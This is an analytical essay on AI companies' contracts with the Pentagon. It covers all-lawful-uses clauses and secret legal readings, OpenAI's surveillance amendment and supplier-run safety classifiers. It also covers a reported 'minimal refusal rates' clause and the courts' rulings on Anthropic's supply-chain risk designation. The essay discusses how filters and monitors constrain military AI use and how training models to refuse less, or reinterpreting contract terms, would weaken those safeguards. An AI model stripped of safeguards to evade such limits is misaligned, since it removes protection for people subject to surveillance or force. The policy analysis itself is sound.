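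In January 2025 President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. That September a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by failing to give Congress 30 days' notice. She did not reinstate them, because he could give the notice and fire them again. The Pentagon office kept working, and in December 2025 its acting inspector general reported that Hegseth had broken department rules by discussing a planned attack on Signal, a commercial messaging app.

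In January 2025, Trump removed two of the Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose majority had found the telephone records programme illegal. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member remained, a Republican. According to The Record, a news site, the board could not open or close projects without a quorum, but its staff could continue those it had already approved.

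Reggie Walton, the former presiding judge of the FISA court, ruled on 21 May 2025 that removing the board members was unlawful. In July, the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended his order while it considered whether Congress had restricted the president's power to remove them at all. It then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the independence of other agencies (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, 2025, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*).

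According to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), the *Slaughter* ruling ended protection from removal for members of independent agencies. That makes it considerably harder for LeBlanc and Felten to win. The government's appeal was evidently still undecided on 13 November 2026, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board's independence.

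### The senior military lawyers

Each military service has a judge advocate general, its most senior uniformed lawyer. Federal law forbids defence officials to interfere with that lawyer's independent advice, but it does not stop the president or the secretary from replacing the lawyer. In February 2025 Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. He said he did not want them to pose "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief", according to *'People Are Very Scared'* (2025). The Navy's top lawyer had resigned a few months earlier.

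Mark Nevitt, a law professor and former military lawyer quoted in Lawfare, warned that the replacements might be "more pliant". Outsiders cannot easily check whether they have been, because their advice is confidential.

*Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected* (Rutledge, 2026) reported in July 2026 that Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, was leaving nearly a year before his term ended. Widmar gave family reasons and the chairman praised him warmly, so his departure alone is weak evidence of pressure. *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that the Senate was considering an investigation into the use of roughly 600 military lawyers as immigration judges and special prosecutors. Lawyers on those assignments are presumably not advising commanders.

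However, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 11 March 2026, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), strengthens the uniformed lawyers on paper. He ordered the services to review how they divide legal work, and required any changes to preserve the judge advocates' statutory independence. He recommended that judge advocates issue the "dispositive" opinions on operations, intelligence and the law of armed conflict, while civilian general counsels handle contracts and procurement. Under that division, the lawyer who negotiates a service's AI contract may have no part in deciding whether a particular strike or search is lawful.

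### How long corrections have taken

Supporters of the existing checks can answer that the worst readings of the law did come out and did not last. Goldsmith argued in *Power and Constraint* (2012) that journalists, courts, inspectors general and activists had watched the presidency after 2001 more closely than any before it and had forced it to change course. The record partly supports him:

| Reading of the law | Adopted | Became public | Time in secret | Ended or overruled | Time from disclosure |
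|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The president may intercept calls and emails without FISA orders | October 2001 | December 2005, in a newspaper | 4 years 2 months | January 2007, when the FISA court took over | 1 year 1 month |
| The president may collect internet metadata in bulk | October 2001 | June 2013, in leaked documents | 11 years 8 months | March 2004, after Justice Department objections | Corrected 9 years before disclosure |
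| "Severe" pain means pain like that of organ failure | August 2002 | June 2004, in a leak | 1 year 10 months | Memo withdrawn June 2004; CIA methods banned January 2009 | Under a month; 4 years 7 months |
| Everyone's call records are "relevant" | May 2006 | June 2013, in a leak | 7 years 1 month | Appeals court ruling May 2015; collection ended November 2015 | 1 year 11 months; 2 years 5 months |
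| The military may attack suspected drug boats | Summer 2025 | Memo still secret on 21 November 2026, as Kalmbacher reported | More than 14 months | Not yet | Not applicable |
| British ministers may order bulk communications data under section 94 | About 1998 | November 2015, by the government | About 17 years | October 2016, by a tribunal | 11 months |

Most of the delay came before outsiders knew there was anything to correct. The telephone records programme ran in secret for seven years, but an appeals court ruled it illegal less than two years after the public learned of it. Interrogation is the exception, since the government withdrew the memo as soon as it became public but used new legal reasoning to keep the methods for years. The internet metadata case is the best evidence for internal correction, because objections inside the government stopped the collection long before any leak.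 But the NSA resumed it under a FISA court order less than four months later.

In every American case where the government's reading of the law became public, a leak or a newspaper revealed it first, not a court, inspector general or congressional committee. The table includes only readings that eventually became known, so it cannot show how many stayed secret or how many were quietly corrected by government lawyers within weeks.

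These periods can outlast a supplier's contract. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was to last two years, according to Tillipman. In every completed case except the interrogation memo, a two-year contract signed on the day the government adopted its reading would have ended before the public learned of that reading. The objection that bad readings eventually fall is true, but it does little to answer the third premise, which is about speed.

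### Britain's section 94

The British case shows that courts can handle secret programmes differently. Section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give a telephone company secret directions in the interests of national security. The section did not mention bulk data, but the signals intelligence agency GCHQ used it from about 1998, and the domestic security service MI5 from 2005, to obtain records of who contacted whom, when and from where, across whole networks. The Home Secretary, Theresa May, acknowledged this on 4 November 2015 while introducing a new surveillance bill.

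Privacy International, a campaign group, took the UK government to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The tribunal can decide legal questions on assumed facts, so claimants need not prove that an agency holds records on them. In the US, by contrast, the plaintiffs in *Clapper* lacked standing because they could not show that the government would intercept their communications.

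On 17 October 2016 the tribunal held that the broad wording of section 94 authorised the collection under British statute. But the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to interfere with privacy only "in accordance with the law", which means under rules that people can find and whose effects they can roughly foresee. Until the government admitted to the collection, nobody could have foreseen it from the wording of section 94, and independent supervision had been inadequate. The tribunal therefore ruled that the collection had breached the convention until November 2015 and complied with it afterwards.

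In July 2018 the tribunal went further and found that many of the directions to GCHQ had been unlawful because ministers had in effect let the agency choose which data to demand. By then Parliament had passed the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which openly permits bulk acquisition under warrant. Exposure led to a public rule and more supervision, but the agencies kept the power to acquire data in bulk.

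Under the tribunal's ruling, an all-lawful-uses clause would have given a supplier unusual protection, because the secrecy itself made the programme unlawful. The US Constitution contains no general rule of that kind, so an American court will not ordinarily find a secret interpretation of the law unlawful because it was secret, though it may find the interpretation wrong.

### Harm that comes before correction

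Conventional tools also cause harm before anyone reviews it, and their suppliers rarely set conditions on how the military uses them. The boat strikes continued while the legal memo stayed secret, and a missile maker would have been no better able to prevent them than an AI company. The fourth premise is true for lethal force, but it gives little reason to treat AI differently from conventional tools.

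This argument has more force where staff time used to limit the harm. In the example of a Pentagon agency that wants profiles of 10 million Americans, each profile takes an analyst ten minutes. A team of 100 analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would finish about 2.2 million profiles in 22 months, which is how long the interrogation memo stayed secret. If a newspaper then exposed the project and the agency stopped, the other 7.8 million people would never be profiled. A language model could finish all 10 million profiles within days, so exposure after 22 months would be too late to prevent any of them.

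The agency could still delete the profiles, much as the NSA deleted its call records in 2018, but that would not undo an arrest or the loss of a security clearance that resulted from a profile. The fourth premise is therefore strongest for the surveillance exception Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's case for the weapons exception depended more on whether the machines were reliable.

### The case for leaving the limit to law

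The case for legality as a sufficient limit begins with accountability for the use of force. Voters can remove a president and members of Congress, but they have no say over a company's chief executive. In his February post, Hegseth contrasted the commander in chief and the American people with "unelected tech executives". Tillipman quotes Sam Altman telling OpenAI's staff something similar: "You do not get to make operational decisions".

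The argument that legality is a sufficient limit fits a principle from the study of civil-military relations. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, has written that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong". Under this principle, an officer who thinks a lawful order is foolish should argue against it and then carry it out, because otherwise the military would choose which policies to follow. If a general with 30 years' service may not overrule the voters' representatives, it is hard to see why a software supplier should be allowed to.

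Abiri also doubts that companies have a mandate, although he credits Anthropic for resisting. He argues that the choice of bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He cites a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and a partner asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for an AI model. The participants' principles overlapped with the company's own by roughly half. The experiment shows that a company's values are a poor guide to what the public would choose, but it cannot show whether the public would reject Anthropic's two exceptions, because it did not test opinion on military surveillance or autonomous weapons.

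Suppliers also have different values, and the next company to insist on an exception may want a less attractive one. In September 2022 Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend his Starlink satellite service to the waters off Sevastopol for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. He refused, saying that agreeing would make his company complicit in a major act of war. People who admire Anthropic's refusal and deplore Musk's need a principle that distinguishes them. One possible distinction is that Anthropic announced its limits before signing, while Musk decided during a war.

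That difference matters to commanders because they plan around the tools they have. Google gave up its work on Maven, the Pentagon's project for analysing drone footage, after its employees protested in 2018. The appeals court that upheld the designation of Anthropic in September 2026 found "ample support" for the department's view that continued use of Claude was a national security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label*, 2026). Even so, a commander can plan for a tool that never performed a certain task, which makes it a different problem from one that stops working halfway through an operation.

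A larger weakness of the mandate argument is that a contract needs the government's consent. Anthropic already excluded its two uses when officials who answered to an elected president signed the July 2025 agreements. If those officials had thought the exclusions illegitimate, they could have bought from someone else. Congress could also pass a law requiring suppliers to serve every lawful purpose. A supplier that offers limited terms declines to sell something, but the government remains free to carry out the operation by other means. The refusal is a "veto" only if no other supplier will do the job, and Altman expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to accept whatever the department asked.

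Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, warned at the time against assuming that "democratic" control is the same as control by the government, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Government control can be undemocratic when officials act in ways that neither voters nor legislators can follow. Even Feaver, whose principle supports the department, told Rutledge it was striking how far Congress had let Hegseth reshape the force without demanding a clear explanation.

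### Readings of the law that voters cannot see

Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, explained in *The Morality of Law* (1964) why secret rules are a defective kind of law. He invented a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's legal system and fails in eight ways. In one attempt, Rex writes a code and announces that he will decide every case by it, but he keeps its contents secret from everyone except his scribe, and his subjects resent this.

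Fuller thought that laws should be public so that people could follow them and criticise bad ones. He also thought that, when laws are not readily available, nothing checks the officials who are supposed to apply them. He further required officials to follow the rules they have announced. The telephone records programme also failed this requirement, because the government applied the word "relevant" in the published statute in a sense that no ordinary reader would have guessed.

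A defender of secret opinions could answer that Fuller was mainly concerned with rules telling citizens how to behave. An OLC opinion tells officials what they may do, and citizens don't need to read it to avoid breaking the law. This answers Fuller's first reason for publicity but not the other two, the last of which concerns officials directly.

ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026) quotes a passage from Engelmayer's ruling that describes a situation much like Rex's. He observed that a commander could "rigorously follow" the boat-strike memo without ever having seen it, if someone had passed on its conclusions.

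A better argument for governments is that publishing a legal opinion may reveal the operation it approves. Voters accept secrecy about troop movements and agents' names because they know in general what the armed forces and spies may do. But to know that, they also need to know how the government interprets the law, and officials can often publish an interpretation with the facts of the operation removed. The argument is particularly weak for the boat strikes, since Hegseth has posted videos of them.

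David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, distinguished shallow secrets from deep ones in *Deep Secrecy* (2010). A secret is shallow if the public knows that the government is withholding something, and deep if the public does not even know that. Stellar Wind was a deep secret until December 2005, so voters in the 2004 presidential election could not hold Bush to account for it. The boat-strike memo is a shallow secret. In October 2025 the Senate voted down a resolution to stop the strikes, and in November 2026 voters went to the polls knowing about them. The strikes therefore have some democratic authority, but it is less clear that the memo's reasoning does, because someone who accepts the strikes has not agreed to whatever else the same reasoning would permit.

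*The Executive Unbound* (2010), by Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, argues that law barely constrains a modern president, but that elections and public opinion do. This view is a problem for defenders of all-lawful-uses clauses, because it makes "lawful" a weak limit and relies on politics to restrain the government. It also depends on the public finding out what the president has done.

Fuller's test supports the critics' argument only in some cases. Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, is public, and so is the manual that treats purchased data as publicly available. Anyone can read them, object to them and lobby Congress, which is now considering whether to write part of the directive into law. The democratic case for letting the law set the limit is strongest when the rule is public but permissive, because a company that wants a stricter rule is then asking for more than voters have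 so far demanded. The case is much weaker for the boat-strike memo and the FISA court's unpublished ruling of March 2026.

Dakota Rudesill, a law professor at Ohio State University, proposed a compromise in *Coming to Terms with Secret Law* (2015). He accepted that some secret law is unavoidable, but wanted the government to announce whenever it creates any and to give it an expiry date. Under that rule, the Pentagon's AI suppliers would have learned in 2025 that the government had adopted a new secret reading of the law on the use of force. They could then have asked whether the new reading affected their models before the department used the models under it.

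## Contract terms that go further, and the cost of insisting on them

Rudesill wanted the government to announce new secret law to everyone, but a supplier could ask in its own contract for similar notice of new legal opinions. This is one of eight terms an AI company could add to an all-lawful-uses clause. The table shows how each term applies in the four cases where the law or its interpretation changes after signing: government lawyers give a statutory word a new meaning (A), the department loosens its own directive (B), a secret court approves a broad reading (C), or Congress permits more (D). "Yes" means the term would still rule out or stop the newly permitted use.

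| Added term | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named laws, cited by date | No, because the text has not changed | Yes, if the clause clearly fixes the old version | No, because the ruling interprets the old text | Yes, if the clause clearly fixes the old version |
| Named prohibition | Only if lawyers cannot reinterpret its words too | Yes | Yes, unless it borrows the statute's words | Yes |
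| Named prohibition with defined terms | Yes, for facts that the definitions cover | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical safeguards run by the supplier | Yes, if they recognise the use | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
| Cleared company staff | Only if they see the use and can stop it | Same as A | Same as A | Same as A |
| Notice of new legal opinions | Warns the supplier but stops nothing | Adds little if the directive is public | Only a warning, and only if the government may disclose the ruling | Adds nothing, because statutes are public |
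| Outside forum for disputes | Yes, if it can reject the lawyers' reading | No, if the new directive is valid | Possibly, if it need not follow the secret court | No |
| Right to leave | Ends later uses, if the supplier learns of them | Same as A | Same as A | Ends later uses |

### OpenAI's claim to have fixed the law

OpenAI published parts of its agreement for the Pentagon's classified networks on 28 February 2026. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so that the department must follow current standards even if it later relaxes them. This would deal with cases B and D.

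The published clauses give the claim only limited support. Of the authorities they cite, only Directive 3000.09 has a date that identifies a version, "dtd 25 January 2023". The contract cites it for the rule that the department must test autonomous systems rigorously before deploying them. The sentence before, which has no date, bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If the department removed such a requirement from its policy, this restriction would cover less. It may not cover much even now, because the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is not obviously the same as human control.

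The surveillance clause lists the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), Executive Order 12333 and "applicable" department directives. The years in the statutes' names don't limit the clause to the versions passed in those years. It would be odd to read "1978" as excluding Section 702, which Congress added to FISA thirty years later.

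The unpublished parts of OpenAI's agreement may include a proper freezing clause. Tillipman wrote that without the full agreement, the public cannot assess how the freeze works or who would enforce it. Howard and Versweyveld's experts had never seen such a clause in US government procurement, and a company that had won the first one would have good reason to quote it. Even a perfect freeze would not prevent case A, because the department's lawyers could still adopt a new reading of the 2023 text.

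### The March 2026 amendment

Two days later OpenAI announced new language on surveillance. Employees of OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and some users were boycotting ChatGPT. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording had left legitimate questions about "novel ways that AI could potentially enable legal surveillance" (TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people*). Amodei had made the same complaint, which a promise to obey the law does not address. The parties had reportedly not signed the revision as of 3 March (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns*, 2026).

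Under the amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment also records the department's understanding that this prohibits deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data. OpenAI had obtained, at least on paper, something close to one of the two exceptions that Anthropic had lost its contract over.

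How much OpenAI obtained depends partly on the amendment's opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman points out that they could either reinforce the prohibition or make it conditional, and she thinks they tie it to authorities that the Pentagon interprets. If she is right, the amendment forbids only what the law already forbids, and it fails all four test cases. OpenAI could reasonably reply that courts usually try to give every part of a contract some effect, and that the conditional reading would leave the words about purchased data with none, because the Pentagon regards buying commercial data as lawful.

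The word "intentionally" is a bigger problem, because the Pentagon's manual treats Americans' records as incidental if the agency was looking for someone else. Tillipman argues that compliance may therefore depend on how the department describes a use rather than on what the model produces. The amendment doesn't define surveillance, tracking or monitoring either, which is how Carson's imaginary general counsel got around it.

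OpenAI also reports that the department "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, will not use the service without a new agreement. The quoted contract language contains no such term. If this commitment binds the department, though, it may matter more than the rest of the amendment, because it is easier to check who is using a model than why. It would still not cover buyers such as Special Operations Command, which bought Locate X but is not an intelligence agency.

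### Defining facts instead of legal categories

A drafter who expects case A can avoid words whose legal meaning is disputed. For example, the clause could read: "The Department shall not use the System to analyse records about more than 1,000 people in the United States unless it suspects each of them individually, however it obtained the records." This wording doesn't depend on what "surveillance" or "collection" means in a statute, so a new legal opinion, a looser directive, a secret ruling or a new act of Congress would not change it. It plainly prohibits the 10 million profiles. It also prohibits Carson's single query about Samsung phones in Tulsa if the model has to go through more than 1,000 people's records to answer it.

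Unfortunately, the definition also covers the department's payroll. A model could not check the pension records of the Pentagon's own staff or look for fraud among its contractors. The supplier would have to allow exceptions for personnel, logistics and so on, and each exception would give the lawyers new words to interpret. "Personnel security", for example, could be read broadly. Definitions of this kind make evasion harder to justify, but don't prevent it.

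The department's main objection to a fixed prohibition is that nobody can foresee every emergency. Anthropic evidently saw this difficulty. Emil Michael later told a court that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting on 4 December 2025, that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. A military official would understandably dislike that. A contract could instead let a judge or an inspector general, rather than the supplier, decide whether to grant an exception.

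### Filters, cleared staff and notice

A filter blocks what its designers trained it to recognise, whatever the current legal opinion is, so technical control is the sturdiest protection in the table as long as the supplier keeps it. OpenAI says that it keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the software that screens requests and answers, and that it runs and updates the classifiers itself. It also deploys only in the cloud, and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. But a model in a data centre could choose targets and send them to a drone over a satellite link, so cloud-only deployment rules out only weapons that must work without a connection.

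Surveillance is hard to filter for a different reason. A request to profile a terrorist's associates looks much like a request to profile a protester's. The contract also may not protect the filters. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if the safety stack blocked a use that the all-lawful-uses clause permits, and the answer isn't in the published text. Altman has told employees that he hopes OpenAI's models will be good enough to keep the government interested "even if our safety stack annoys them". It sounds as though the department is tolerating the safety stack for now.

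Anthropic had much less control than OpenAI describes having. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude were purely contractual. The company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. A monitor in the government version gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores. Its two prohibitions would have remained in force under the contract in all four test cases, but the company had almost no means of discovering a breach.

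Staff with security clearances could supply some of that knowledge. OpenAI says that its cleared engineers help the government and that its cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". But a clearance does not entitle anyone to see a legal opinion or a FISA court ruling, and an engineer who saw something troubling could not describe it to uncleared colleagues. The company would need at least one cleared lawyer with authority to suspend the service. Staff might also come to see things as their customer does. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge quoted by Biddle, said that the 2025 contracts show engineers "working in lockstep" with the department. All four of those agreements contain a provision for sharing data in both directions.

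If the government had to give notice of new legal opinions, those staff would know when to look. GSA already requires contractors to report within seven days any change that weakens a model's guardrails, and a notice term would put a comparable duty on the government when its lawyers change their reading of a relevant law. Congress accepted a version of this principle in 2008, when it required certifications to telephone companies to identify the statutory provision they relied on. A supplier might learn only that a new classified opinion on commercial data existed, but that would be enough to prompt a question. The government would probably resist even this, since in the boat-strike case it has objected to telling a federal judge which people have read the memo.

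### The disputed "minimal refusal rates" clause

The department seems to have wanted fewer technical limits than OpenAI describes. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports on a contract document, P00003, that the government released in its lawsuit. The document expands OpenAI's 2025 agreement and requires the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day.

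OpenAI replied that the released document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed agreement does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The denials may well be true, but the government handled the document strangely. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that this one was the executed version, retracted that within hours, and said days later that the correct version would follow at some point.

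The update OpenAI signed on 27 February for the classified networks has a section under the same heading, but the government blacked out all of its text. Outsiders therefore cannot see what, if anything, replaced the disputed words.

Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means "little or no safeguards". It could also mean something milder, since the public version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for an airstrike and almost any military customer would want a model that refuses less often. Either way, the draft shows that the department asked for changes to the model as well as the contract, as Hegseth's January memo had demanded. A supplier that kept its filters but trained the model to stop refusing requests would remove one layer of protection without changing its published red lines.

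### Who would hear a dispute

If the department and a supplier disagree about whether a use is permitted, the type of agreement determines how the dispute is resolved. Ordinary procurement contracts fall under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. The company first sends a written claim to the contracting officer, who works for the agency. If the officer rejects it, the company can appeal to a board of contract appeals within 90 days or sue in the Court of Federal Claims within twelve months. The process is slow, and the disputed use normally continues in the meantime, but an independent body eventually interprets the contract.

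An "other transaction" agreement has only the dispute procedures that the parties negotiate, though the parties may copy those of the Contract Disputes Act. Tillipman could not tell in March which kind of agreement OpenAI had signed, because the company had used "agreement", "contract" and "deal" interchangeably. Documents obtained by The Intercept suggest that it was an other transaction, since the February terms seem to update the 2025 agreement, which was one. A supplier with such an agreement may still be able to sue for breach in the Court of Federal Claims, but its legal position there is less certain.

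A determined supplier that was free to negotiate could write something better than the standard procedure. The parties could name three retired judges with security clearances, give them fourteen days to rule, and suspend the disputed use until they did. The panel would work well in case A. It would not help by itself in cases B and D, because it would have to agree that the new directive or statute had made the use lawful. It also would not help a developer whose model reaches the military inside another company's product. As Tillipman notes, that developer's rights may depend on a private contract with the integrator.

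Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that a supplier cannot count on its usual last resort, the right to end the contract. When President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products on 27 February, he gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

### Two supply-chain laws and two courts

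The same day, Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The department relied on two statutes, and small differences in their wording may largely explain why only one designation stood.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2011 defence authorisation act | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
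| Feared conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing an unwanted function, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Feared effect | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review it |
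| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld on 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin decided the California case almost entirely for Anthropic. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated 2 March, the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an operational veto by restricting operations "beyond the limitations imposed by law", and that this met the statutory definition of a supply-chain risk. The department thus treated a contractual limit stricter than the law as a security threat in itself.

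Lin answered that § 3252 covers covert acts and hacking, not open disagreement over contract terms. She wrote that a vendor does not become a potential adversary of the United States by asking probing questions or "stubbornly" insisting on a term. She also found that the stated reasons looked like a pretext. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close here" on a new contract. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael had written it himself while negotiating with the company.

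She ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a chance to respond beforehand. Hegseth had also ordered every company that does business with the military to stop all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute allowed the order. But the ruling did not restore Anthropic's contract, and MeriTalk noted that the department could still lawfully choose another supplier.

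The appeals court in Washington had shown less sympathy from the start. On 8 April it refused to pause the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference in how the department obtains AI during an armed conflict (MeriTalk). At the argument in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao focused on the technology's unpredictability. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

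Judge Katsas's majority opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relied on three facts. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude that prevent certain tasks. Those restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation then under way overseas had also left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

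None of this involves sabotage or malice, so the ruling depends on reading "manipulate" broadly enough to cover a supplier openly limiting what its product will do. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) says that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reasoning, and argues that the statute's legislative history points to a different kind of threat. The text offers some support for both the broad reading and a narrower one. Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018 where the older law had "an adversary" and "subvert", which suggests that it no longer wanted to require hostility. But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often interpret a general phrase by the examples before it. It is also hard to see why Congress would write "maliciously" about unwanted functions if any deliberate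 limit on a product counts as manipulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticised Hegseth's decision at oral argument, dissented over the reach of the 2018 act. The majority thought it was the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

The two courts also described the same events differently. Lin recorded only one episode of refusals, in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. She described the overseas dispute as a question that an unnamed Anthropic executive had put to a software vendor. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. On free speech, Katsas held that the department had excluded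 Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. Yet the government had told Lin that its concern would remain "regardless of DoW's contractual rights", because Anthropic could secretly alter a future model. If so, the department might have excluded Anthropic even if it had accepted the term.

Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic in the appeals court, including ones from former senior national security officials, from former service secretaries and retired officers, and from former defense secretary Leon Panetta. The only brief for the department came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, but his argument deserves more weight than that count suggests. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Thayer objected that Lin had discounted the uncertainty a military faces when a critical vendor "reserves control over lawful military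 uses of its technology". Commanders do need to know what a tool will do, but this concern applies better to a company that runs its own filters in the cloud, as OpenAI says it does, than to one that could neither see nor change its deployed model.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had apparently not acted on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the court was likely to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

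Both courts accepted that the department may prefer a supplier that agrees to its terms, but they disagreed about how far it may go in acting against one that refuses. Neither court decided what "lawful" means in an all-lawful-uses clause or whose interpretation counts, and neither had to, since Anthropic never signed such a clause. They also did not rule on whether the law permits the surveillance and weapons that Anthropic wanted to exclude.

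### What insisting cost

The agreement that Anthropic risked by refusing was worth at most $200 million over two years. In the record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its total revenue for 2026 by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of the contract. It also estimated that they would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the department by 50 to 100%. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

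On 26 March Lin blocked the measures before her, so most of the estimated loss did not happen. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, though Lin thought this revealed little about what would have happened without her injunction. The dispute also won Anthropic some customers. Tillipman reported that the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most popular app in Apple's App Store. A small supplier of battlefield software could not expect similar public support.

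The appeals court's ruling makes several of the terms in the table riskier to ask for. Katsas counted built-in restrictions as part of the risk, which let a supplier enforce a prohibition without relying on the department's lawyers. He also counted a dispute about whether a particular use was permitted, although a supplier can hardly enforce any contractual limit without raising such questions. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology industry association CCIA, warns that the decision widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

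The ruling allows a designation in these circumstances but does not require one. The department accepted filters, security-cleared staff and a prohibition on domestic surveillance from OpenAI in the same week it punished Anthropic. Stricter terms apparently depend on the department's willingness to grant them, so a supplier has little security if the relationship deteriorates.

### What Congress could change

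The annual defence bill for 2027 would bar the government from designating a domestic company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the July hearing before Lin. The account mentions a change to only one statute. If that is § 3252, the bill would change the law under which Anthropic won but not the one under which it lost. The department could also still buy from someone else.

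Congress could instead set the limits, so that suppliers don't have to. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would write the directive's phrase about human judgment into statute. This would settle case B for that phrase, but not case A.

The most developed proposal for purchased data is the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from obtaining many kinds of customer records from third parties "in exchange for anything of value". The phrase would be hard to reinterpret because it describes a fact rather than a legal category. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, over the Biden administration's opposition, but the Senate never voted on it. In 2023 the House also added limits on the Pentagon's data purchases to its defence bill, but negotiators removed them from the final version. Presidents of both parties have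 wanted to keep the power to buy such data.

Negotiators were still working on the 2027 defence bill on 18 November. Any bill Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the new members take their seats, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
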